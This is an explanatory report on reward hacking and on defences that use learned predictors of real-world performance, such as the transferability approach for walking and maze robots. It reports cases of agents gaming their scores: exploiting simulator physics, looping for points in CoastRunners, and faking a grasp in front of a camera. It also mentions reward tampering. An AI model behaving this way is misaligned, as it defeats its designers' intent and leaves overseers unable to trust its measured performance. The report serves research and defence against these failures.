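# Reward hacking of training environments, and learned predictors of real-world performance as a defence

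## Training environments, exploits and learned estimates of real-world performance

Reward hacking is a machine-learning failure in which a program raises its training score by exploiting a flaw in its training set-up, without getting better at the task its designers intended. It occurs in simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models. Designers usually repair each flaw once they have found it. Another defence is to run a limited number of real trials, or record how real users react, and fit a model that predicts how well a behaviour will do outside training. Researchers then optimise that prediction together with the training score. The defence's success depends on whether the prediction holds for behaviours that nobody has tried yet, which optimisers tend to produce.

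### Agents, policies and scores

An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. Today the policy is usually a neural network that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each possible action. The agent learns in a training environment, which may be a simulator, a game, a suite of software tests or another artificial setting with a scorer.

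*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) explains that training in simulation is practical because real-world measurements can be expensive, slow and hazardous, while simulated data are cheap and quick to produce. But simulators rest on idealised assumptions and often leave out friction, air resistance, changes of light or sensor delay. Engineers call the resulting difference between a behaviour's effects in simulation and in reality the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap.

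In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called reward, for what it does, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses it for breaking the mug. The learning algorithm runs the agent's policy network many times and adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

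In evolutionary search, a program measures each candidate in a population with a fitness function, discards the low-scoring ones and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the high-scoring ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot, for which an intuitive fitness function is the distance it walks before it falls. This report uses "training score" for both reward and fitness. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search use only this score and have no access to what the designer wanted.

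### Reward models and the KL penalty

Some tasks have no formula for success. Few people could write down what makes a summary good, but most readers can say which of two summaries is better. A reward model is a neural network that researchers train on human judgements like these and then use to score new outputs.

At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered 64,832 comparisons in which a person had picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Their reward model gives a number r(x, y) to summary y of post x. The logistic function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts the difference between two such numbers into the predicted probability that a person prefers one summary to the other. Training minimises the average of

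−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

and so pushes the preferred summary's number above that of the rejected one. The researchers then used r as the reward in reinforcement learning. People preferred the summaries of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries managed 43%. The judgements were noisy, however. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, which limits how accurate any model of such judgements can be.

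This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has since become a standard stage in the training of language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and for that reason considers it prone to over-optimisation and in need of some restraint. The common restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a starting policy. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used,

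total reward = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy under training assigns to summary y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy assigned to it, and β sets the price. If training has made a summary ten times likelier than it was at the start, the charge is about 2.3β. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, hence the name.

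Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had such a penalty, and one variant also kept collecting human labels during training and periodically retrained the reward model. The penalty measures distance from the starting policy, which is only loosely related to how much human data lies near a given output. It is therefore a rough substitute for an uncertainty penalty, which grows where the reward model has little data.

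### Where an exploit can lie

An exploit is a behaviour that raises the training score through a flaw in the environment or the scorer, without a matching gain in real-world performance. The flaw can lie in the simulated physics, the scorer, or a component learned from data. Reward hacking, which some researchers prefer to call specification gaming, happens when an agent learns exploits as it is optimised. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking.

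In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims found flaws in his simulated physics when he evolved virtual creatures that swam and jumped. His simulator computed motion in discrete steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when a body moved fast. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which turned the errors into free energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims patched both faults, and the creatures then evolved physically realistic ways of moving.

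The hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) shows how late such an exploit can appear. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million rounds later the hiders had begun to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after a total of 380 million rounds the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box across the floor to the shelter.

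Box surfing was possible because the agents' movement action applied a force to their own bodies whether or not they stood on the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold on to it and carry it along. The reward was sound, since the seekers did find the hiders. The fault was in the simulated mechanics, and a robot on a real floor could not have used it.

The best-known example of a flawed scorer comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on those points. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it returned. It caught fire and ran into other boats, but scored on average 20%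 higher than human players. The game's mechanics worked as intended, and the mistake was to treat points as a measure of racing. Still, Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon or with the targets laid out differently. A designer therefore cannot judge a reward function apart from its environment.

Whether an exploit counts as a flaw in the environment or in the reward can depend on how designers fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe two exploits in a training environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents that earned reward for damaging enemy units let the enemies' shields regenerate so that they could damage the shields again. In experiments without that intermediate reward, agents left the zone in which the simulator gave them control. The game's own control program, which was fairly competent, then took over and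 fought for them. The designers fixed this by changing the boundary rule. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the designers had instead deducted reward for leaving the zone, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

Learned reward models can fail in several ways. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. A model trained on those choices supplied the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The error here was in the human data, but Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a reward model can also generalise poorly from sound data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*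 (2016) had warned that a learned reward over a space with many dimensions may be open to hacking if it takes absurdly high values along even one of them.

Better learned scorers reduce exploitation but do not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models as verifiers, which decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. The strongest verifier agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. Even so, the panel rejected 15–21% of the criteria that this verifier newly credited as training went on for medical questions, and 19–28% for science questions. These shares did not grow during training, but they did not fall to zero.

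An agent may also interfere with the scoring process, for instance by altering the code that computes the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes it from reward gaming, in which the scoring process is intact but assigns a high reward to the wrong behaviour. According to the paper, improving the reward model can solve reward gaming in principle, but whether it can in practice is one of the largest open questions for the approach.

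### The learned estimate as a defence

Let S(π) be the training score of a policy π, and R(π) its real-world performance, meaning how well it does the intended task where people use it. Training yields S in abundance, while each measurement of R costs a real trial or a real user's time. The learned estimate E(π) is a model fitted to the available real data. It may predict R directly, or it may predict how far the training environment can be trusted for a given behaviour, as in an early experiment with a walking robot. The defence is to maximise S and E together, either as a weighted sum,

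S(π) + λE(π), with λ > 0,

or as two separate goals. With separate goals, the search keeps every policy that no other policy beats on both counts, and the engineer picks a compromise among them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback in its plain form is a limiting case, in which no separate S exists and the reward model supplies the whole score apart from the KL penalty.

Suppose an ordinary walking gait has S = 10 and R = 8, while a slide that exploits faulty simulated friction has S = 14 and R = 1. Training on S alone selects the slide. If training instead uses S + λE, with λ = 1 and E predicting R correctly, the gait scores 18 and the slide 15. But if the real trials included nothing like the slide, E might extrapolate from ordinary gaits and predict a performance of 6 for it, raising its score to 20. The outcome here depends on coverage, the extent to which the data behind E include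 behaviours like those the optimiser will find. E is itself a learned component with flaws that the optimiser can exploit. If optimisation continues past the region where E is accurate, it may reach overoptimisation, the stage at which further gains in E lower R.

How much the errors in E matter also depends on how designers use it:

- As an objective, E enters the quantity that training maximises. The search benefits from everything E gets right, but it is also drawn towards any behaviour that E overrates.
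- As a constraint or filter, E excludes policies whose estimate falls below a threshold, and training maximises S among the rest. There is no gain in pushing E beyond the threshold, though an exploit that E wrongly passes remains available, and S will favour it.
- For choosing among finished policies, designers train on S alone, compute E for each result and deploy the one with the highest estimate. Errors in E can then mislead only that final choice, a smaller risk when the candidates are few. The drawback is that E cannot help if every candidate relies on an exploit.

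Other defences need no such estimate. Designers can repair the environment, as Sims did, but they have to find each flaw first. They can randomise it, varying friction, masses or lighting between training runs so that a policy that depends on one particular setting scores badly in the others. Or they can train in the real world, which removes the simulator's errors but not any flaw in the scorer, and requires trials that are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

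Comparing the learned estimate E with these alternatives requires knowing whether exploitation fell in each case. Only a separate measurement of R can show this, because an exploit of E also raises the combined objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises practitioners to record real task metrics separately from the training reward. If exploitation did fall, it also matters whether the agent found something else to exploit, perhaps in the scorer or in E itself. Another open question is which behaviours were missing from E's training data when the optimiser reached them.

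## A walking robot, a maze robot and the transferability objective

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, tested a learned predictor in evolutionary robotics, where researchers use evolutionary search to design robots and their control programs. They evolved controllers in simulation for a four-legged walking robot and for a small wheeled robot in a maze, with only about six to eleven trials on the physical robot in each run. They used those trials to fit a model that predicts how closely the simulator matches reality for a given controller. The search then used this prediction as a second objective alongside simulated fitness.

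The method is based on the hypothesis that high fitness in simulation conflicts with good transfer to reality. The fittest controllers in a simulator often outperform the others because they exploit an effect that the simulator models badly, so selecting for fitness also selects for exploiting that effect. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013), a short introduction to the method, contrasts this with engineers, who usually know where their simulation tools fail and avoid relying on them there. The method tries to give an evolutionary search similar information.

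Other groups have met the same problem. A press release from IRIDIA, an artificial-intelligence laboratory in Brussels, describes a comparison of the most popular methods for evolving neural-network controllers for robot swarms. Most methods gave good results in simulation, but on real robots the differences between them practically vanished, and none of the controllers was satisfactory.

### The quadruped in simulation and in reality

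The team built the walking robot from a commercial kit and gave it eight motors, two in each leg. Each motor swung back and forth once a second according to

α(i, t) = (5π/12) · dir(i) · p₁ − (5π/12) · p₂ · sin(2πt − φ(i))

Here α(i, t) is the angle that motor i should take at time t, and 5π/12 radians is 75 degrees. Evolution could change only p₁, which shifts the middle of the swing, and p₂, which sets its width. Both lie between 0 and 1. The term dir(i) is 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, so diagonally opposite legs have the same posture. The phase φ(i) is 0 for the upper motor of each leg and π/2 for the lower one, so the lower motor follows a quarter of a cycle behind. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. The Bullet physics engine simulated the robot's motion, and a motion-capture system tracked the real robot.

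Ordinary evolution in simulation produced a large reality gap. Over ten runs, the best controllers covered 1294 mm on average in simulation and 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviations were 55 mm and 425 mm, so controllers with similar scores in simulation covered very different distances on the robot.

Koos and colleagues also tried simulation with a diversity objective, which rewards a controller for differing from the others. This helps keep the search from settling early on one kind of gait. The average distance rose to 1379 mm in simulation and fell to 385 mm in reality. The 26 mm drop means little given a spread of over 400 mm, but the extra 85 mm in simulation brought no gain on the robot, as the hypothesis predicts.

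Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two familiar weaknesses in simulators of legged robots. Their models of ground contact do not capture slipping accurately, so any gait that depends on complicated contacts will behave differently on the real robot. Dynamic gaits, in which the robot is often off balance, are also harder to simulate than steady ones because small errors grow quickly when the robot is unstable.

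The search space had only two parameters, so it was small enough to map. The team ran 5,500 ten-second trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and interpolated the remaining points. They made a matching map from 5,500 simulated trials. As far as the team knew, nobody had previously been able to see a real robot's fitness landscape beside its simulated counterpart.

The simulated landscape had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one important peak. The high-fitness regions of the two landscapes overlapped only in a small area around one of the simulated peaks. In one corner, controllers did well in simulation and very badly in reality, so a search that climbed the simulated peak there would return an exploit. In the shared area, many controllers covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, a distance comparable to that of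 hand-tuned gaits. Their simulated and real movements also looked alike.

Mouret and colleagues infer from this map that, for many physical systems, engineers can build a simulator that is accurate for some of the possible behaviours. The method relies on this assumption. It searches for good behaviours among those the simulator models accurately, so it can't find a useful one if none of those are good.

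### Evolving for fitness and transfer together

Nobody would run 5,500 real trials merely to find out where a simulator can be trusted, so the algorithm has to learn this from a handful. It begins with a measure of disparity. After a controller c has had a trial on the robot, the algorithm compares the robot's path with the path that the same controller produced in simulation:

D(c) = Σₜ ‖x_sim(t) − x_real(t)‖²

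where x(t) is the position of the robot's centre in three dimensions at time t. If the robot moves exactly as it did in simulation, D is 0. Low disparity means high transferability.

A surrogate model, which is a cheap substitute for an expensive measurement, then predicts the disparity of controllers that have had no real trial. Its inputs are three descriptors, b(c), taken from the simulation: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its heading at the end. Simulated robots often jump unrealistically when they hit the ground, for instance, and an unusual height can reveal this. The quadruped experiments used inverse distance weighting, which averages the measured disparities and gives most weight to the trials whose descriptors are closest:

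D̂(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ D(cᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / ‖b(c) − b(cᵢ)‖^q

where each cᵢ is a controller that has had a real trial and q is a positive power, commonly 2. Suppose two gaits have had trials and showed disparities of 1 and 9. A new gait whose descriptors lie at distance 1 from the first and distance 3 from the second gets weights of 1 and 1/9, and a predicted disparity of 1.8.

Such an average cannot exceed the largest disparity measured so far. A gait very different from any the robot has tried may therefore look safer than it is, and the formula has no uncertainty penalty to correct for this. The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on which controllers are chosen for the few real trials.

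The search uses Pareto selection to maximise simulated fitness and minimise predicted disparity as two separate objectives. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Take three gaits that cover 1300, 900 and 850 mm in simulation and have predicted disparities of 9, 1 and 2. The 900 mm gait dominates the 850 mm gait because it goes farther and has a lower predicted disparity. It does not dominate the 1300 mm gait, which goes farther but has a higher predicted disparity. The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto front, which an engineer can use to see how much simulated fitness they would give up for each improvement in predicted transfer.

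NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives, uses this comparison to decide which controllers survive. In each generation it pools the parents with their offspring and sorts them into layers. The first layer contains every controller that no other dominates, the second contains those that are undominated once the first layer is removed, and so on. The algorithm fills the next generation one layer at a time. When only part of a layer fits, it selects controllers with few others close to them in objective values, which spreads the population along the trade-off.

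Koos and colleagues added diversity as a third objective. They also tested diversity in simulation alone, without real data, and it did not increase the distance the robot covered in reality. Diversity by itself therefore cannot explain an improvement in the full method.

The team ran a few real trials before the search and the rest during it, rather than running them all beforehand and leaving the surrogate fixed. As the population moves towards high simulated fitness, the later trials test gaits that the search currently favours, where real data are most needed. In the version that Mouret and colleagues describe, every 20 generations the algorithm picks the member of the population that differs most from the others and tests it on the robot. The result is added to the surrogate's data and affects all later predictions. (The full paper uses a different selection rule and number of generations.)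 With 40 controllers and 200 generations, a run of this version involves about 8,000 simulated evaluations and about ten real ones.

When the search ends, the engineer sets a minimum level of transferability and chooses the controller with the highest simulated fitness among those that meet it. The learned estimate is an objective during the search and a filter at the end. Mouret and colleagues regard the procedure as essentially optimising fitness under a constraint, and note that other constrained optimisers could replace NSGA-II.

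### How far the quadruped walked

With about 11 real trials per run, the transferability approach produced controllers that averaged 906 mm in simulation and 848 mm on the robot. The gap between the two averages shrank from 883 mm to 58 mm. Real distance roughly doubled, while simulated distance fell by 30%. The controllers therefore exploited the simulator much less. There is no sign in the averages that they exploited the surrogate instead, since widespread exploitation of it would have lowered the distance measured on the robot.

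*20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) later summarized the quadruped work similarly. High-performing gaits from the transferability approach differed in fitness by less than 10% between simulation and reality, while the best gaits from simulation alone differed by more than 100%.

The method's average result was still a little under 60% of the best possible distance, which Mouret and colleagues estimated at about 1500 mm both in simulation and on the robot. They had expected such a compromise. The best gaits in simulation tend to be highly dynamic and rely on unrealistic effects, and the best gaits in reality are probably finely tuned too. A method that favours accurately simulated gaits will therefore tend to miss gaits that work well on the robot but are simulated inaccurately.

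Evolution directly on the robot has no reality gap, which makes it a demanding comparison. The team gave it 20 real trials per run, enough to test four controllers in each of five generations. Controllers evolved with the transferability approach walked farther after about half as many trials, but the statistical support is weak. The full paper reports p < 0.1, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. In the short introduction, Mouret and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the approach achieved the best real fitness at p ≤ 0.006. In the full paper, that p-value is for the comparison of disparities.

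The task also suited direct search unusually well, because it had only two parameters and many good gaits. In a larger search space, 20 trials would cover a much smaller share of the possibilities. It is reasonable to expect the simulator to help more there, though the quadruped experiment could not test this.

Another competing method started with the best controller found in simulation and adjusted it on the robot through ten steps of stochastic gradient descent, which searches for local improvements. The resulting gaits were significantly better than those transferred without adjustment, but still much worse than those from the transferability approach. Judging by the map, this may be because a controller that starts on one of the simulator's false peaks can be too far from the real peak to reach it in ten small steps.

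A simple alternative is to repeat the simulation several times, test the best controller from each run on the robot and keep the one that performs best. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well this would have worked. The ten simulation-only controllers had a mean distance of 411 mm and a standard deviation of 425 mm. Since none of the distances was negative, at least one must have been about 800 mm or more, which is close to or above the transferability approach's average. Finding that controller would have taken ten real trials, about as many as the transferability approach used, and roughly ten times as much simulation. The quadruped results show that a learned estimate can make a single evolutionary run dependable, but they are much weaker evidence that it uses real trials better than repeating the simulation would.

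### Jakobi's envelope of noise

For the maze robot, Koos and colleagues compared their method with an older defence that needs no real trials during the search. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) observed that a simulator only has to be accurate in the things a controller relies on. The designer should therefore choose a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that suffice for the task, and make it impossible to score well by relying on anything else.

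Jakobi calls the chosen interactions the base set. Everything else in the simulation that a controller could come to depend on is an implementation aspect, present only because a program has to give it some value. The designer varies the implementation aspects so widely from trial to trial that a controller can score reliably only by ignoring them. The designer also varies the base set slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate the errors in its model. Fitness is an average over several trials, so it favours controllers that succeed under all the variations.

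The variation has to happen between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues at the University of Sussex had tried to prevent exploits by adding more sensor and motor noise than the real robot had, and they kept it at the same level throughout. Because the noise was always present, some controllers evolved to make use of it. They scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

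Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a round robot less than 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive along the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a light shining from one side, and turn towards that side at the junction. To do this it had to avoid the walls and remember which side the light was on.

The simulation used two separate corridors instead of a T-maze. The virtual robot drove along the first, which was straight, and after a set distance the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. The robot's sensors had a range of about 8 cm, so their readings were much like those at a real junction, except that the wall behind the robot had no opening. Jakobi treated that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, so the sensors facing it returned high values in some trials and low or random values in others.

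Several other features changed between trials as well:

- The corridors were between 13 and 23 cm wide, and the first was between 40 and 60 cm long.
- The lit stretch was between 2 and 12 cm long, with the light on either side.
- The robot started up to 22.5 degrees off the direction of the corridor.
- An offset of up to 1 cm per second in wheel speed made the robot drift into a curve, and the response of the infrared sensors changed too.

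The program was about 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables. An evolutionary run took about four hours on a workstation of the time. Jakobi calculated that the same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. He then loaded a typical evolved network onto the Khepera and ran 60 consecutive trials in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot succeeded in all 60, even though the 11 cm corridor was narrower than any in training.

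In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square. Other researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the physical robot in about 36 hours. Those controllers were around 80% reliable under suitable lighting but failed completely when overhead lamps flickered on and off. Jakobi built a crude simulation that modelled only what held true under almost any lighting, which was that camera pixels pointing at the white shapes returned brighter values than pixels pointing at the black walls. Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could return any value in the simulation. Controllers evolved this way could pick out the triangle on the real robot under the flickering lamps. Evolving controllers on the physical robot had avoided simulator errors but left them dependent on the lighting in which they evolved.

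Jakobi called identifying implementation aspects the hardest part of his method, since many are subtle by-products of modelling. Exploits survive if there is too little variation, and no reliable controller evolves if there is too much. He described his rules as general guidelines that could not guarantee success. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no generic way to decide what to vary and how, so the method may take many experiments and much adjustment of the simulator. They find it especially hard to see how to add noise for a legged robot. In the transferability approach, the surrogate learns from real trials some of what a designer using Jakobi's method has to know in advance.

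### The maze robot

Koos and colleagues based their second experiment on Jakobi's T-maze. Their robot was an e-puck, another small wheeled machine, and they trained its controllers in a simple two-dimensional simulator. All ten runs of the transferability approach produced a controller that solved the task on the real robot, after an average of about six real trials. Training in simulation alone succeeded in three of ten runs, as did their version of Jakobi's method.

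A difference of ten to three is unlikely to be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p of about 0.003. Runs of the transferability approach were therefore more likely to end in a working controller than runs of simulation alone. However, they also had more chances to succeed, because each could try several controllers on the robot and stop at the first one that worked, while a simulation-only run tested a single controller once.

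The experiment lacked a baseline of repeated simulation runs, each followed by one real test, until one succeeded or six had failed. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of six works is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

At a success rate of three in ten, ten series of six attempts would each include at least one success about 29% of the time, so the transferability approach's perfect score would not clearly show that it is better than repeated attempts. This estimate is loose because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At the low end, six attempts would produce a success only about a third of the time, and at the high end almost always. Repetition would also take more computing, since each attempt needs a complete evolutionary run. The transferability approach uses real trials to guide the search while it is still running,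 which may well be more useful than testing finished controllers one by one, but the maze results do not measure how much more useful.

The comparison with Jakobi's method is even less informative. Koos and colleagues caution that they could not reproduce it exactly, because the ranges for varying the parameters were unspecified. Jakobi's report of March 1997 does state ranges for its T-maze. It also varies wheel speed and infrared response between trials. These variations belong to the base set, which Jakobi varied to make controllers tolerate an inaccurate model of the robot, and neither is in the list of parameters that Koos and colleagues varied. Their three successes in ten may therefore reflect one attempt at the method more than the method itself. Jakobi's own 60 successes are no better as a direct comparison, since they come from repeated trials of one network on a different robot.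 But they do show that careful variation can produce a very reliable controller without real trials during training.

### Modelling disparity or modelling real fitness

Mouret and colleagues give two reasons for using ten real trials to predict disparity rather than the more obvious target, real fitness. First, a fitness model built from a few trials will be as imperfect as any simulator, so searching for the controller with the highest predicted fitness is likely to open a new reality gap. Second, fitness is harder to learn than disparity. To predict from a controller's parameters how far the robot will walk, a model has to account for the physics of the legs, the motors and the ground, and a few recorded paths are unlikely to provide enough information for that.

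Recognising where a simulator fails can be much easier than predicting what the robot would really do. A threshold on frequency might be enough to flag fast gaits that do not transfer, and a threshold on height could flag unrealistic jumps. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also describe simulated robots that "explode", breaking apart at the joints so that the main body flies off at high speed. A learning algorithm can reject such cases without knowing how the real robot would have behaved. It can also learn that a simulator without aerodynamics is unreliable for some movements, which takes far less data than learning aerodynamics.

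The team tested this reasoning on the quadruped with two surrogate models of real fitness, one using inverse distance weighting and the other using Kriging, a statistical interpolation method that also estimates its own uncertainty. Both produced better gaits on the real robot than simulation alone, but neither significantly improved on evolution directly on the robot. The transferability approach had the highest average of all treatments. This gives limited support to the choice of disparity. The search space had only two dimensions, which should make fitness about as easy to model as it can be, and the advantage over direct evolution was uncertain.

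Disparity has drawbacks. It is symmetrical, so a gait that goes farther in reality than in simulation scores as badly as one that falls short by the same amount. When it compares whole paths, as it did here, it also counts differences that may not matter for the task. A robot that covers the expected distance but veers to one side would have a high disparity even though its fitness was unchanged. Mouret and colleagues also mapped a version based only on the difference in distance covered, and found that it, too, marked the false peak in the corner as untransferable and a large part of the shared area as transferable. They conclude that the best measure depends on the task and the simulator. The designer therefore has to choose a measure before there is much real data to guide the choice.

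Later work suggests that predicting real fitness can succeed if the simulator first narrows the set of candidates. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe an experiment with a damaged six-legged robot, in which evolutionary search produced thousands of different gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one, then searched for the gait that worked best on the damaged robot. It found high-performing gaits for every kind of damage tested, within about a dozen real trials. The simulator again supplied most of the knowledge and the real trials showed where it could be trusted, although the search on the robot optimised performance itself.

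Other researchers have applied the original objective to new problems. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) used it in a method that evolves many gaits at once, so that a six-legged robot can walk in any direction. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review, cites a study that measured disparity across the designs of a flapping robot, whose motion is hard to model. The review also notes that the simulator's accuracy still limits the process. More trials can map the region where the simulator works but do not enlarge it.

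Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that any simulator will be both fast enough for evolutionary search and accurate enough to make transfer easy. They would like future simulators to give a confidence level with each fitness value. One could estimate it by simulating the same behaviour many times with different values for friction and other parameters, and measuring how much the result changes. This resembles Jakobi's variation between trials, except that the spread in results is used to estimate how far the simulation can be trusted. The method would require no real data, but it could reveal only weaknesses related to the parameters that the designer had thought to vary. They also suggest a shared database in which users of the same simulator record how their simulated behaviours performed on real robots, so that no single laboratory would have to supply all the trials.

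## What a few real trials taught the transferability model

Researchers know the true disparity only for the few gaits they have tried on the physical robot, so they cannot check the surrogate model's predictions for the rest. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux therefore ran follow-up experiments with two simulators, using a crude one as the simulation and an accurate one to stand in for reality. A "real" trial then required only computing time, and the team could compare predicted with actual disparity.

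The crude simulator was very easy to exploit. Its best gaits covered about 14,000 mm, ten times farther than the 1,400 mm that was at most possible in the accurate simulator, which stood in for reality. This gap made the setup a harder test of the surrogate than the physical quadruped, for which the best simulated and real distances were about equal.

### How the surrogate rates a new exploit

Suppose the surrogate uses inverse distance weighting with a power of 2, and a new gait lies at distance 1 from a trial that showed a disparity of 0.1 and at distance 3 from one that showed 2.0. The prediction is

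(1 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 2.0) / (1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.29

Such an average cannot exceed the largest measured disparity, here 2.0. For a gait far from both trials, the two weights are almost equal, so the prediction approaches the plain average, 1.05. If the search finds an entirely new kind of exploit with a true disparity of 50, the surrogate still predicts about 1.05, which makes the exploit look like a gait of middling quality.

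Because of that error, a Pareto search may discard an honest gait in favour of an exploit. An exploit that covers 14,000 mm in simulation already has higher fitness than every honest gait. If its predicted disparity is 1.05, it dominates an honest gait that covers 1,300 mm and has a predicted disparity of 1.2.

A single trial of the exploit changes this. Once the surrogate's data include the disparity of 50, it predicts the right value for the exploit and high values for gaits very close to it. But the new value also raises the predictions for honest gaits. For example, suppose an honest gait is at distance 0.5 from the trial that showed 0.1, 1 from the exploit and 3 from the trial that showed 2.0. Its predicted disparity rises from about 0.15 to 9.9, although its nearest neighbour transferred almost perfectly. Inverse distance weighting therefore underestimates the disparity of an extreme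 exploit before anyone has tested it, and afterwards may predict too high a disparity for too many of its neighbours.

### More trials and better descriptions

With about 25 trials, the surrogate's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual disparities and a normalised error of 0.43. With about 45 trials, the error was about an eighth lower, at 0.38, and the correlation was nearly the same, at 0.74.

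The correlation is probably the more relevant figure during the search, because Pareto comparisons depend on which of two gaits has the lower predicted disparity, not on the size of the difference. A correlation of about 0.75 is enough to steer a population away from the worst regions, but it is less reassuring about the gait the search finally returns. The search favours gaits with high simulated fitness and low predicted disparity. An exploit whose disparity the model badly underestimates has both, so the errors that matter most are likely to be over-represented among the gaits selected.

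When the team gave the surrogate a poor description of behaviour, extra trials raised its normalised error from 0.72 to 1.13. The surrogate used inverse distance weighting, which fits every measured value exactly and so cannot treat any of them as noise. If the descriptors omit whatever causes a gait to fail, a good gait and an exploit can have almost the same description. Each new trial then adds a value that may be very wrong for its neighbours, and one very large disparity can spoil the predictions around it, as in the example above.

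The choice of descriptors therefore limits what the surrogate can learn, however many real trials are run. Mouret and colleagues discuss using either the controller's parameters or the robot's movement in simulation as input. Small changes in the parameters can alter the movement greatly, and a neural network is hard to turn into a list of numbers that a simple model can use. The movement is usually a better guide, because an unrealistic jump shows up in the robot's height whichever parameters produced it. A designer still has to guess which features of the movement will reveal an exploit before seeing it.

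### Which gaits to try

The value of a trial also depends on which gait is tested. Results got worse when the team removed the diversity objective. Diversity alone had not helped the quadruped in the experiment without real data, so here it probably helped by improving the surrogate. Without that objective, a population tends to converge on whatever scores best in simulation, so the trials all test a few similar gaits and give the surrogate little to compare.

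Always testing the most unusual gait in the population worked less well than choosing at random among all gaits that were sufficiently new. This is probably because the most unusual gaits are often useless, such as falling over or spinning on the spot, so testing them covers only the edges of the space of behaviours. A random choice among sufficiently new gaits still avoids repeating old trials, but it more often tests the kinds of gait that are common in the population.

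The short introduction by Mouret and colleagues describes the rule that did worse. Later work used more randomness. The algorithm that evolves many gaits at once, discussed below, picks a gait at random from those it has found.

### Good behaviours that the simulator gets wrong

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux concede that the best real behaviour may be one that the simulator models badly. The simulator may underrate the behaviour, for instance because a useful slide over the floor looks like a fall in simulation. Such a gait has low fitness and high disparity, so neither measure favours keeping it. Or the simulator may give the gait a high score but wrongly predict how the robot achieves it. Its fitness then keeps it in the population despite its disparity, but the final threshold for transferability will probably exclude it. More trials do not help in either case, since they would only confirm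 that the simulation is wrong.

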